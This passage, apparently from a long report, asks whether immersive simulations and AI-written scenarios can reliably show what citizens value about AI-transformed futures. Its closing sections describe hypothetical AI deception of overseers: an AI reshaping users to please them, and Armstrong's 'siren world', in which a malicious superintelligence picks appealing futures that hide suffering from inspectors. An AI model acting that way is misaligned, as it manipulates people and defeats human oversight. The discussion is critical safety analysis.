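| Total | −1 | +2 | −2 |

Everything she learned was true, yet her answer changed from no, which was right, to yes, and her total went from one point away from its fully informed value to four points away. A simulation that taught her a third of the truth about every feature might have served her better, but simulations convey free time much better than dependence.

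Rosati also raises the possibility that a person could reject advice from an informed version of herself because that version is no longer really her. Rosati is not sure how serious this problem is, but she thinks we can respect the informed point of view as long as it addresses the concerns that made us seek it.

Shemmer considers a harder case, in which the informed counterpart has converted to a religion. The information permitted the conversion but did not require it. The convert wants his original self to convert too, but it would be unreasonable for the original self to do so just because the convert recommends it. Shemmer therefore requires that advice be justifiable, at least in principle, to the person who receives it or to someone that person has good reason to trust.

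A researcher could apply this by asking the citizen to explain her new answer to someone who has read only the paragraph. If she points out that parents would see more of their children, the reader can weigh that himself. If she can say only that he would have to experience the day to understand, either she learned something that words can't convey or the day put her in a good mood.

### What only living it can teach

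The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that much of what matters in life's largest decisions can't be conveyed in words. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she describes two ways an experience can transform someone. It is epistemically transformative if it teaches them something they could learn only by having it, such as what an unfamiliar fruit tastes like. It is personally transformative if it changes what they care about. Having a child is often transformative in both ways.

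Paul illustrates the problem with a person who is offered the chance to become a vampire. Her friends have all accepted, and they say they love their new lives but cannot explain them to a human. She can't work out how much she would like being a vampire, because she doesn't know what it is like. She also can't simply trust her friends, because becoming vampires may have given them a vampire's tastes. She therefore has no value to assign to being a vampire in an expected-value calculation.

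Paul argues that prospective parents can't simply rely on surveys of existing parents, because the averages may not apply to them and deferring to the surveys would mean no longer choosing from their own point of view. She suggests choosing partly on whether one wants to discover what the new life is like, whatever it turns out to be. This suits an individual better than a government, since a citizen who chose a future without work out of curiosity would be imposing it on everyone else.

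A simulation can supply some of the knowledge Paul has in mind. It works best for experiences that last minutes and consist mostly of sights and sounds, such as living beside a busy road or waking to a crying baby at three in the morning. It cannot supply the parent's love for that baby, which may make the waking bearable. Likewise, it can show the citizen what a free afternoon looks like but not how it feels to go ten years without anyone needing her skills.

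A short simulation produces almost none of the personal change, and a longer one creates a new problem. After a year in a simulated society, the citizen might have acquired its tastes. The simulation would then have caused the transformation more than previewed it, and she would be in the same position as the vampires. Her old and new selves might disagree, and there would be no neutral version of her to decide between them.

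Some philosophers would side with the new self. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that a life's value for someone depends on how she feels about it while living it, not on how she would feel if she had never lived it. If so, the citizen's verdict after two hours carries little weight, whether favorable or not, because she has only visited the life she is judging. But it would be dangerous for a government to rely on this principle, because it could then justify almost any policy by saying that people would get used to it.

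### When is a changed answer a corrected one?

Debiasing a judgement means removing an identifiable error from it, not just changing it. An argument by the philosopher David Enoch shows why the error must be identifiable. As Sobel recounts it, we have good reason to put a new battery in a watch because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to improve. Enoch concludes that people who think desires determine what is good for us have no good reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones.

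Sobel replies that informed desires have a better claim because they respond to what the option is like. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The organisers clean her palate between flavours, vary the order and make sure she is equally hungry for each. They don't need to know the right flavour in advance, only that people who have just brushed their teeth are poor judges because toothpaste distorts taste.

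This suggests a practical three-part test for simulations. First, researchers should state in advance which error the simulation is meant to reduce and how they will measure it, using a measure that doesn't depend on the answer they hope for. Second, they should show that participants make less of that error after the simulation than similar people do after a good text or video. Third, they should show that the simulation doesn't introduce another error of comparable size.

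Naming the error in advance matters because almost any change looks like a correction afterwards. A researcher can say that the citizen overcame her attachment to the way things are if she switches to yes, or naive optimism if she switches to no. The last condition guards against the problem in the table above, where the simulation corrected her view of free time but made her overall judgement worse.

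Scope insensitivity can meet the first condition if it is tested with some care. Researchers have no agreed figure for how much more people should offer to save a larger area, but they can check whether offers for the parts add up to the offer for the whole. Chung's headset group offered £7.20 on average for 20% of the Amazon and £12.76 for 50%. If another group learned that the first 20% was already safe and paid for, its members should offer about £5.56 for the remaining 30%, apart from the small effect of having less money left. Offers well above that would be inconsistent with the headset group's, whatever the forest is worth.

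Virtual reality has not yet met the second condition, since Chung's headset group was barely more sensitive to scope than the iPad group. The implausibly large premium in the Spanish honey experiment is a reason to be cautious about the third condition.

Misjudgments of emotional impact can be checked against the clearest standard, how people later feel. Railton's theory relies on a similar check. He imagines a second dehydrated traveller, Tad, who wants clear fluids and drinks them. Tad soon perks up while Lonnie stays listless, which is evidence that Tad's desire matched his interests better than Lonnie's did.

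Suppose a worker predicts that a year after losing her job to a machine, with her income secure, she would rate her life satisfaction 3 out of 10. People who have been through it report 6. A simulation that raises her forecast to 5 cuts the error from three points to one. One that raises it to 9 leaves the error at three points, but a researcher who checked only the direction of the change would call it a success. Researchers should also measure each person's error, because the average forecast can be right even when half the group is far too pessimistic and the other half far too optimistic.

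The third condition is hard to meet here, because even a simulated day that reminds the worker of pleasures she had overlooked cannot show her how well she would adapt.

The shift towards utilitarian choices does not meet the first condition. More people push the man off the footbridge in virtual reality than endorse pushing him on paper. Many utilitarians would say that the readers were wrong, because an instinctive aversion stopped them from saving five people. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill an innocent person would say that the simulation led people to make a serious mistake. Neither view can be checked against a later event, like Tad's recovery, or against a calculation with a correct answer.

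Informed-desire theories do not settle the question either. Mill's test excludes moral considerations, and Railton's adviser tells A what is good for A. Neither is meant to show whether A may push the man off the bridge. Lewis's account covers moral values too, but it leaves open how widely people share them. Under ideal conditions, one person might want to be someone who would push the man, and another might not.

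Researchers could still use the test for narrower errors that both sides recognise, such as not realising that the man will die or pressing the wrong button. If a clearer scene reduced those errors and more people then pushed, the researchers could conclude that better-informed people push more often, but not that pushing is right. A developer who trained an AI system on the virtual choices because they were "debiased" would be taking the utilitarian side of the dispute without arguing for it.

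## When does an immersive scenario manipulate?

A designer may have manipulated someone if a simulation changes her answer without correcting an identifiable error. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning. It differs from rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and from coercion, which relies on force or threats. Philosophers disagree on a more precise definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics that people ordinarily call manipulative, including charm, exaggeration, guilt trips and nagging, and describes problems with each of the main definitions. Simulations are especially hard to classify because they direct attention and stir feelings, which can help people reason or stop them from reasoning.

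### Levers, hidden influence and reflection

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares manipulation to adjusting a person's three psychological levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to whatever matters most. Someone acts manipulatively when he tries to move a lever away from what he regards as its ideal setting. Suppose Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack manipulates Jill if he reminds her that she may soon lose her job, hoping that anxiety will make her give in, even though he says nothing false.

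Noggle relies on the influencer's own view because he models manipulation on lying. A person who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is wrong but isn't lying. Gillian Brock raised the counterexample of an advertiser who uses emotional associations and sincerely believes in them. Noggle accepts that neither this advertiser nor a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is manipulating anyone, though he condemns the racist on other grounds. His account also implies that an enthusiast isn't manipulating anyone if she fills a simulated future with happy people because she expects them to be happy.

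Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. In *Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes an experiment that fits this definition well. For a week in 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users. Those who saw fewer negative posts wrote fewer negative posts themselves, and the same was true of positive posts. Users had no easy way to notice which posts were missing.

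Nagging is the obvious counterexample to the hidden-influence account of manipulation. A parent whose teenager nags for a new phone knows what the teenager is doing and why, yet most people would call the nagging manipulation. Defenders of the account can reply that a parent who gives in has still made her own decision, though for a poor reason.

Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, proposes that an attempt to influence people is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage their capacity for reflection. The word "sufficiently" keeps the definition from covering a friend who recommends a plan in a cheerful voice. It also makes manipulation a matter of degree, so people can reasonably disagree about borderline cases. In one of Sunstein's examples, which is close to an immersive scenario, a seller makes an outcome such as winning the lottery vivid and appealing,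 when a more neutral description would let people weigh it properly.

Sunstein acknowledges a difficulty with judgements that people rightly make without reflection, such as whether they like a food. Changing such a judgement with vivid pictures may be manipulative even though the person had no reason to deliberate. The virtual street with tall and low trees raises the same problem. People don't need to deliberate about which trees they like, but a designer could sway them by putting golden evening light behind the tall trees and leaving the low ones in shade.

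Social pressure fits awkwardly into all of these accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an early example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a patient takes a drug because the doctor will be upset if he refuses. He knows what is happening and may have no false beliefs. A participant might similarly say yes because two friendly members of staff have spent the afternoon fitting her headset. Noggle has since extended his account to cover pressure, arguing that pressure gets people to act against their better judgement. In his later book, Sunstein doubts that any single definition will cover every case.

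### Four scenarios and three verdicts

The accounts give different verdicts on the kinds of simulation that researchers have already built:

| Scenario | Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | Hidden influence | Too little reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| An avatar speaks for one option | Manipulative if the designer thinks the picture is too rosy | Manipulative if the participant can't tell that the case is one-sided | Somewhat manipulative, since she can ask questions but hears one side |
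| Two avatars both describe a bright future | Not manipulative if the designer sincerely wants a fair comparison | Manipulative if she can't tell that the designer ruled out failure | Mostly not manipulative, though she can't weigh the risks |
| A film raises concern for refugees | Not manipulative if the designer thinks the concern is deserved | Not manipulative if the organisers state its purpose | Depends on what else viewers see and how long they have to think |
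| A narrator suggests the harmful act | Not manipulative unless the designer thinks the suggestion is misleading | Mostly not manipulative, since everyone hears it | Manipulative if the designer meant to steer a rushed choice |

Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who built the avatars of people's future selves, describe a misuse that would be manipulative under all three accounts. A career counselling app has partnerships with certain employers, so it generates vivid future selves only for careers with them. Its owners know that the picture is selective and hide the reason. The user is unlikely to be suspicious because the advice comes from her own aged face, in her own voice. If the designer were instead a counsellor who had nothing to gain and sincerely believed that medicine would suit the user, he would not be manipulating her under Noggle's account. He still would be under the hidden-influence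 account, unless she knew that he had chosen which future she would meet.

The accounts disagree in a similar way about the two optimistic futures. Poonsiriwong and colleagues made both avatars optimistic to keep the comparison fair, so on Noggle's account they did nothing manipulative. But a participant would struggle to discover the slant, because the avatars would draw on positive memories even when asked about failure. Telling her beforehand that both lives were best cases would remove the hidden influence, though she would still have to guess what an ordinary life on either path was like.

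Noggle discusses a case very similar to the refugee film, in which someone vividly describes starving children in Rwanda so that a listener will give their suffering the weight it deserves. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling" and does not consider it manipulative. Sunstein is similarly reluctant to condemn a politician who argues for same-sex marriage by evoking the lives of same-sex couples, or a government that uses graphic images to discourage texting while driving.

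A film that is acceptable in a campaign may still be inappropriate in a consultation. If a government shows citizens a film that evokes concern for refugees before asking them about asylum policy, it has already decided how much concern refugees deserve, which is a large part of what it is supposed to be asking. Even if the film is accurate and the concern is deserved, officials can't then report the answers as an independent reason to adopt the policy.

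In the fourth scenario, Francis and colleagues' virtual footbridge, participants heard the voice clearly, so its influence was hardly hidden, but they had only ten seconds to reflect on it. But Sunstein insists that manipulation must be intended, and the voice may have been meant only to tell participants what they could do.

Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless. As the encyclopedia explains his view, a manipulator disregards whether his method shows people any reason to do what he wants. That would cover a designer who added a dramatic prompt only because it got more people to act, and perhaps an AI system that adjusted scenes until enough people agreed.

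A designer's intentions matter much less for deciding whether to trust an answer than for deciding whom to blame. If the light in the virtual street happens to make the tall trees look better, nobody has manipulated anyone, but the city may still plant the wrong trees. Organisers therefore need to look for slant even when they are sure the designer was honest.

### Is plain text any more neutral?

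The best defence of immersive scenarios is that no neutral alternative exists. A paragraph that leaves out feeling can distort answers, as Satterfield's dry survey questions can. A surgeon describing an operation can give the survival rate, the death rate or both, but if she gives both, she must put one first. Written scenarios can also carry their authors' hopes. In *Let's Talk Futures*, a review of human-computer interaction research, Sanchez, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that seemingly neutral accounts of the future can oversimplify how technology affects daily life. Such accounts often express the interests of people invested in the technology. By this argument, organisers who choose text also choose a slant, and they are less likely to notice it.

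This is a good objection to treating text as the standard for judging everything else, but it doesn't follow that designers may slant a simulation as they like. In the encyclopedia's analogy, Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway carriage so crowded that passengers can't avoid bumping into one another. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse what Jones did.

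Slants also differ in size. Sunstein considers a health campaign which warns that people who ignore its advice will triple their risk of dying from heart disease. If the risk rises from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, the warning is true, but it will frighten people far more than the two figures would. Any description of a risk has to use some frame, but people who hear only that the risk has tripled can't work out how small it is. If they saw both figures, they could work out the tripling for themselves.

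Researchers can measure how much a format lets its designer influence people's answers. They could ask supporters and opponents of a policy each to produce an accurate text and an accurate simulation, then randomly assign each citizen to one of the four. Suppose 45% say yes to the policy after reading the supporters' text and 37% after reading the opponents' text, a gap of 8 percentage points. If the figures for the simulations are 66% and 30%, a gap of 36 points, then the simulation gives its designer four and a half times as much influence as the text.

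A bigger gap could also mean that each simulation taught people more about its side of the question. To check, the researchers could show another group both simulations in random order. If these people's answers depend on which simulation they saw last, the format is probably swaying them more than informing them. The experiment could also support the defence of immersion. If the order makes little difference, but these people answer differently from people who read both texts, the texts may well have left out something that mattered.

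### Does it help to tell people?

Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend telling users, "This is one possible future, not a prediction", and repeating this during the conversation. They also recommend telling users who see only one option that this is the case, and explaining how it might influence them. On the hidden-influence account, a warning that users understood would end the manipulation. Whether it would also undo the effect on their answers is an empirical question.

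Most of the evidence comes from experiments on nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that steer people without forbidding anything. The most common nudge is a default, the option people get unless they choose another. A team led by the economist George Loewenstein tested defaults in hypothetical choices about end-of-life medical treatment. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the default worked about as well when the researchers warned people in advance, and when they told people afterwards and let them change their decision.

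Other researchers have mostly found the same. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviews experiments on charity donations, food choices and unpaid work, and finds few in which disclosure weakened the nudge. One exception is an experiment by Gråd and colleagues, in which the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50% when the nudge was disclosed. A meta-analysis of 117 results from 23 publications, *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (2025), found that nudges had a larger effect on behaviour when people were told about them.

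Some disclosures may fail because people don't take them in. Michaelsen cites several experiments in which about half of participants or fewer could answer simple multiple-choice questions about the disclosure. In two experiments by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, about a third of people noticed a preselected option without any disclosure, and almost 60% noticed it when a message pointed it out. A disclosure can also persuade people itself. When Paunov and colleagues tested one such message separately, it seemed to influence people more than the default it was supposed to reveal.

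This is good news for supporters of nudging, because governments can be honest about a nudge without making it useless. But it is a problem for value elicitation, where a warning is meant to keep the designer's influence out of the answer. An organiser could disclose everything, and so avoid manipulation on the hidden-influence account, yet still collect answers as slanted as before.

The evidence is only indirect, because 88% of the results in the meta-analysis concerned defaults and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory. People may accept a default because it saves effort or looks like a recommendation, and a warning changes neither reason. Nobody knows whether a warning would better counter the influence of two hours of pleasant scenes. Researchers could test this by warning a random half of participants that the designer favours the policy and portrayed the neighbour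 as contented for that reason, then checking that they understood the warning.

Warning participants early is still worthwhile. Michaelsen describes experiments in which people who learned about a nudge afterwards thought worse of whoever had designed the choice, and others in which telling people in advance did not have this effect. Sunstein concludes that individual consent justifies manipulation but transparency doesn't. A participant can agree to an experience that she knows will play on her feelings, but she can consent only for herself, not for everyone else who will have to live under a law based on her answer.

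### Showing the other side and handing over control

Presenting opposing scenarios addresses the slant more directly than a warning does. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend it as the default and argue that it engages people without pushing them in one direction. It also stops a designer from leaving out the option he dislikes. But two opposing scenarios can still share an assumption. In their study, every future self described its life in terms of achievements, everyday happiness and a sense of purpose. A participant who cared most about a duty to her parents might have heard little about it from either avatar, and adding a third avatar built the same way would not have helped.

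Organisers could ask people who disagree about the policy to write the scenarios, and have them show each option turning out both well and badly. But if an option goes badly for one person in 20, giving the bad outcome as much time as the good one would make the option look far riskier than it is. The organisers would have to state the odds separately, and people might still forget them and remember only the scenes.

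Another proposal, from Poonsiriwong and colleagues, is to give participants more control by letting them flag mistakes, ask for a new version of the avatar or edit its story. This makes sense for a simulation of someone's own life, because she knows whether her future self sounds like her. It helps much less with a society that nobody has lived in. The citizen can correct her avatar's taste in music, but she can't tell whether the simulated tax system would pay for everyone's income. She might also edit out whatever made her uncomfortable, including the parts she most needed to see.

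Letting participants control the order and pace of a simulation has a drawback too. In the avatar study, participants who met more than one future self chose which to meet first. That respects their wishes, but the order may reflect what they already preferred, so researchers can't separate the effect of the order from the effect of that preference. A better compromise would be to assign the order at random and then let people revisit any scene, question any character and stop whenever they like.

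Organisers also shouldn't assume that participants who feel in control and free to disagree are hard to persuade. In the avatar study, participants who began with a stronger sense of agency were, if anything, more likely to change their decision, although this result was not statistically significant. They may simply have been more confident about acting on something useful they had learned.

### A week to think, and a second answer

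If Sunstein is right, the natural remedy is to give people time to reflect. He uses psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slower deliberation, and points out that manipulators often target fast thinking to avoid deliberation. Removing the ten-second limit from the footbridge dilemma would be an obvious improvement if the aim is to learn what people think is right. After the citizen's simulated day, the researcher could wait a week before asking for her final answer, by which time her good mood should have passed.

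But during the wait she may forget what she learned as well as lose the mood. If she returns to her original no, the effect of the pleasant afternoon may have worn off, or she may have forgotten what the neighbour told her about household budgets. The researcher could test her memory of the main facts and give her a written summary before she answers again. If she still says no, the earlier yes probably depended on the mood or on vivid details that had faded. If she says yes again, that is somewhat reassuring, but a striking image can last much longer than a week and keep making one outcome seem more likely or more important.

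The last safeguard is to explain to the participant how the designer staged the day and ask whether she endorses the change in her answer. This fits Sunstein's observation that people who have been manipulated often feel betrayed, with good reason, once they learn what happened. It also lets her take back a choice she made by mistake or on impulse, as some participants in the footbridge experiments wished to do.

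Her approval would prove much less than her objection. Wu's experiment with swapped responses showed that people readily endorse answers they have come to think of as their own. Philosophers of free will illustrate a deeper problem by imagining what the encyclopedia calls global manipulation, in which someone reprograms all or most of a person's mental states, for instance by engineering her brain. If the manipulator also chose the values by which she judges the result, she might sincerely approve of everything he had done to her.

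Two hours in a headset could do something similar, but only on a smaller scale. Suppose the citizen used to judge a life mainly by whether other people needed her. The simulated day repeatedly drew her attention to how pleasant each hour felt, and she now judges lives more by that. When the researcher asks whether she endorses her new answer, she applies the new standard and says yes. Her approval isn't independent evidence, because the simulation produced both the answer and the standard she used to check it. Asking what her earlier self would have thought doesn't settle whether to trust the new answer, since she may have cared too much about being needed and the day may have helped her see this.

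Researchers can test how far to trust people's endorsement of their new answers by giving them opposite experiences. They could assign half the citizens to a pleasant version of the day and half to a bleak one, then explain the staging to everyone a month later and ask whether they still endorse their new answers. If 90% of each group do, and the two groups' answers contradict each other, endorsement mostly reflects which version people experienced. If many in one group take their answers back while the other group keeps theirs, the researchers learn something about which change survives scrutiny, provided that both groups understood the explanation equally well.

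It would also help to record, before the citizen puts on the headset, what she would consider a good reason to change her mind. She might say she would accept a society without paid work if people in it still felt useful. If she later changes her answer because the neighbour seemed to feel useful repairing boats, she is at least applying a standard that the simulation didn't give her. The researcher would still need evidence that real people in such a society would feel as useful as the neighbour did, because a designer who knew her standard could easily have written him to meet it.

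## Can a simulated future with transformative AI be trusted?

Nobody can yet check whether people in a society without paid work would feel as useful as the neighbour did, because no such society exists. The same problem affects any simulation of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Rahwan and colleagues, who call experiments on technologies that do not yet exist "science fiction science", ask whether such experiments can have prospective validity. A simulation has prospective validity if people respond to it as they would to the real future. Most experiments become a worse guide to behaviour as society changes, but the hope is that these will become a better one as the world comes to resemble the simulation.

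### What immersion cannot fix

Rahwan and colleagues describe three threats to prospective validity. First, participants may not respond as future users would, because they have to guess how they would feel about an unfamiliar technology in an unfamiliar setting. Second, researchers may depict the technology inaccurately. About 20 years ago, surveys asked people how comfortable they would be with nanotechnology that enhanced their mental abilities, but nanotechnology has not developed in that direction. Third, society may have changed by the time the technology arrives. The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, made people more willing to accept care robots.

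Immersion helps only to show how participants would react to a scenario. A headset might show someone what it is like to be lifted out of bed by a robot, but not whether care robots will look like that one or whether there will be another pandemic. The neighbour in the citizen's simulated day repairs boats because the designer assumed that people will still want a human to do it. The designer also gave the neighbour the attitudes of someone alive today, but by the time such a society exists, its adults may have grown up thinking of paid work much as we think of domestic service. A more realistic simulation would make these guesses more convincing without making them more accurate.

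Rahwan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to study technologies that have reached at least the stage of a small prototype, level 4 on NASA's nine-level scale of technological readiness. The technology's effects should appear quickly enough to measure in an experiment. For example, researchers can study whether people find it acceptable for parents to choose an embryo's traits, but not how stigma against the rejected traits would develop over decades. The change should also be moderate, like those brought by credit cards, text messages or in-vitro fertilisation. For AI, they recommend studying narrower applications, such as self-driving cars or a system that decides which patients to treat first.

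This is good advice for getting a valid result, but it excludes most of what citizens would want a say in. A society without paid work, for example, would take years to develop and would change nearly everything at once.

The speed of AI progress also makes "near" hard to define. Rahwan and colleagues note that experiments on cooperation between people and autonomous agents seemed highly speculative until conversational agents such as ChatGPT suddenly spread. A simulated office run by AI agents could be out of date before its designers publish their results. But fast progress also lets researchers check their predictions sooner. They could question people in the simulated office now, then ask them the same questions once they work in a real one. If the answers matched, researchers would have some reason to trust similar simulations of the next few years, but little reason to trust a simulation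 of a society without offices.

Studying one application at a time can also give a misleading total. Suppose a town has ten services, from schools to courts, and a resident values automating any one of them at +1 as long as people still run the rest. Each pair of automated services lowers the total by 0.3, because she has fewer people to turn to when something goes wrong. Ten separate studies would each measure a gain of 1, suggesting a total gain of 10. But ten services form 45 pairs, which subtract 13.5, so automating everything would leave her 3.5 points worse off. Even a study of two services together would measure a gain of 1.7, so it would not show the council that automating all ten would be a loss.

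### Playing the president

In a role-play, participants partly work out the future for themselves. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes a game in which players act as the leaders of governments, companies and other organisations while AI advances. A game usually has four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. In each turn, players negotiate and then take public and secret actions, such as regulating a product, poaching researchers or spying on a rival. A facilitator decides the results, sometimes using random numbers. Afterwards, players discuss what surprised them and which of the facilitator's decisions they disagree with.

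In one game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, and most people were content thanks to a universal basic income and other social services. This society resembles the one the citizen visited, but the players heard about it from the facilitator rather than experiencing it as ordinary residents. The facilitator had also decided what effects their actions would have.

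There is some evidence that acting out a situation reveals things that imagining it does not. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on forecasting decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices both did badly when they only imagined themselves in someone else's position. Groups that took the roles and interacted with one another predicted the real decisions much more accurately.

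However, predicting what a government will do is different from finding out what people want. Avin and colleagues also cite findings that people interpret the same briefing differently depending on their assigned role. A player cast as a defence minister may try hard to win an AI race that, as a citizen, she would prefer nobody to run. Her moves are evidence about the pressures on ministers, much as what Yahaba residents said when speaking for 2060 partly reflected the role the organisers had given them. The game also focuses on powerful people and, as Avin and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out marginalised ones.

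The game developed into Intelligence Rising, in which teams representing states and technology companies compete to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games and almost 200 hours of play. It reports that big changes in players' beliefs are possible and that playing different actors fosters empathy. But these are the impressions of three facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. A separate study of the game's influence on players, using surveys and interviews, was under way.

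Even a well-measured change in players' beliefs would be hard to interpret. Players often began by worrying about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and moved on to catastrophic risks as the game progressed. They may have thought more deeply, or the game may have steered them, since one of its purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks and its technology becomes more dangerous with each turn. The players were also unusual, because in at least 25 of the games more than half of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

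The facilitators' views also changed. Over four years they became more accepting of China "winning" an AI race, provided an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They had watched games in which the side that was behind started a war to stop the leader from deploying its system. Their change of view could reflect a real insight into how races end, or the rules they wrote and the decisions they made as referees.

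The game's record on predicting technology is mixed. Its designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected in reality, partly to challenge players' assumptions, and the faster pace proved more accurate than their own estimates. However, they built the game around large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and by 2024 they thought small startups were leading the most innovative work. A simulation can therefore be right about the speed of change but wrong about who leads AI development, which matters to anyone deciding whom to trust with AI.

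### How much the choice of scenario settles

Designers who want to show people a good future with advanced AI first have to decide which kind. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts existing proposals into five overlapping clusters and lists each cluster's assumptions. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The middle column below shows what a simulation of each cluster might contain.

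| Vision | What a participant might see | What the designer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance makes cooperation pay | Former rivals trading peacefully | Nobody seized decisive power before cooperation took hold |
| Many communities with different values | A family moving from one community to another | People can still leave when a far more capable AI wants them to stay |
| A waypoint, with permanent choices postponed | A public debate that is still open | The institutions that keep options open do not become permanent themselves |
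| A bargain between humans and AI | People living well in their share of the universe | The AI systems keep their side of the deal |
| AI works out what people would want on reflection | A society that suits its residents remarkably well | The AI can work this out without distorting or replacing their values |

People who disagree about these visions mostly disagree about the assumptions in the last column. A participant who spends a pleasant day watching a family move house has not considered whether anyone could stop a powerful AI from preventing the move. Her approval shows that she likes freedom of movement, but a survey could have shown the same thing for much less money.

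According to the same post, the vision people prefer depends heavily on what they fear. People most worried about extreme misuse of AI will tolerate more concentrated power, while those most worried about society becoming stuck with the wrong values want power spread out, even if some disorder results. Two citizens with identical values could therefore prefer opposite visions. A simulation's designer could also sway both of them by changing their forecasts rather than their values. A news report about a terrorist with an engineered virus could move them towards central control, and one about a dissident who can't get a train ticket could move them away from it.

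Simulations also suit some visions better than others. The post distinguishes visions that specify a destination from those that specify a process for reaching a good outcome, whatever that turns out to be. A destination is easy to show in virtual reality, but it is much harder to make a process of carefully postponing decisions appealing, even though postponing them may be wise for people who don't yet know what to aim for. If organisers compared the two this way, participants would probably rate the process lower than it deserved.

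Most positive visions also skip the transition, when AI is already powerful and the institutions to manage it are incomplete. The citizen wakes up in a comfortable flat after the transition has gone well. She therefore compares her present life with a good outcome that is already assured, but a government must decide whether to begin the transition without knowing how it will end.

### When an AI writes the scenarios

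AI already writes some of these scenarios. Language models wrote the letters from 2050 and the memories of the future selves that young Americans talked to. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes more than 410,000 generated scenarios in which values conflict. The researchers used them to test AI models, but the same scenarios could be shown to people. Reading them all at one minute each would take a person more than three years of full-time work. Even 1,000 two-hour simulations would take a full working year, so something other than the participants has to choose which ones they see.

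Model refusals can narrow the set of scenarios before anyone chooses among them. In that project, the models refused many requests about sensitive topics, and the researchers left those scenarios out. A public consultation using the same method could have few scenarios about sex, violence or extremism, even though these are subjects developers most need guidance on.

In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) proposes that a superintelligent AI give each person a simulated universe that continually adapts to what they want. This would avoid combining billions of conflicting preferences into a single set. He thinks it might also be desirable for users to forget that they are in a simulation. He describes the choices they would make there as a goldmine of data for aligning AI.

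These choices would be much less useful than Yampolskiy suggests. His proposal assumes that researchers have already found a way to learn what individuals value, so it can't be how they learn this. People's choices in a private universe also affect nobody else, and Yampolskiy would let users be kings or villains. Someone who enjoys ruling a simulated empire hasn't shown how she thinks a real country should be run. An AI that adapts a world to its user can also change the user until she likes the world. Yampolskiy assumes a well-aligned AI that would not manipulate people to raise its feedback score, but this is a strong assumption about a system whose purpose is to please them.

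### One person with a veto

A more cautious approach has a person inspect the future an AI proposes before it takes effect. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) considers this as a safeguard for a plan in which a superintelligent AI works out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. The programmers might appoint a "last judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at the outcome and return a single bit, 1 to go ahead or 0 to stop.

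Yudkowsky is unsure whether letting someone from the present judge a future is a good idea, because it gives people in the past a veto over the future. He imagines Americans in 1800 seeing their country in 2000. Abolitionists would have been glad that slavery had ended, but even most of them would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition had been a mistake. He thinks something in our own future is certain to horrify us too, however well things go. A judge who reacts with horror may have found a catastrophe or be showing the prejudices of her time, and a more vivid view of the future would probably strengthen both reactions.

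Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later encyclopedia entry, illustrates the dilemma with ancient Greeks who have built such a system. They may reject the result if they look at it, because it contains too few glorious deaths in battle, but if they don't look, an unnoticed fault may turn their world into paperclips. Looking could also be dangerous, since a simulated future might contain things that hijack the viewer's mind.

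The entry suggests giving the judge's verdict to the system and preventing any other information from reaching the programmers if the verdict is no. In its example, the volunteer sits in a room with explosives that go off if the verdict is no. The secrecy is meant to stop the programmers from revising the plan after each refusal and trying again until they get the future they personally like. A single yes-or-no verdict gives the judge very little power over the outcome, but ten are enough to pick out one future from 1,024.

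The same thing would happen if a government showed a citizens' panel one simulated future after another until the panel approved. Each refusal would be a real veto, but the panel would eventually approve whichever future best overcame its objections. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the related point that adding a judge doesn't remove the urgent need to decide what an AI should aim for. A panel can reject every future it sees without anyone having designed a good one.

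### Futures selected for looking good

In 2014 the researcher Stuart Armstrong described what could go wrong if an AI searched for futures that inspectors would approve. He imagined a malicious superintelligence that must answer honestly and carry out whichever future people choose, but can decide which futures to show them. It would look for a future that seems irresistible and hides terrible suffering where nobody will look, which Armstrong called a siren world. Such a world could exist because any inspection is far simpler than a whole world, so there is much that inspectors would never think to check.

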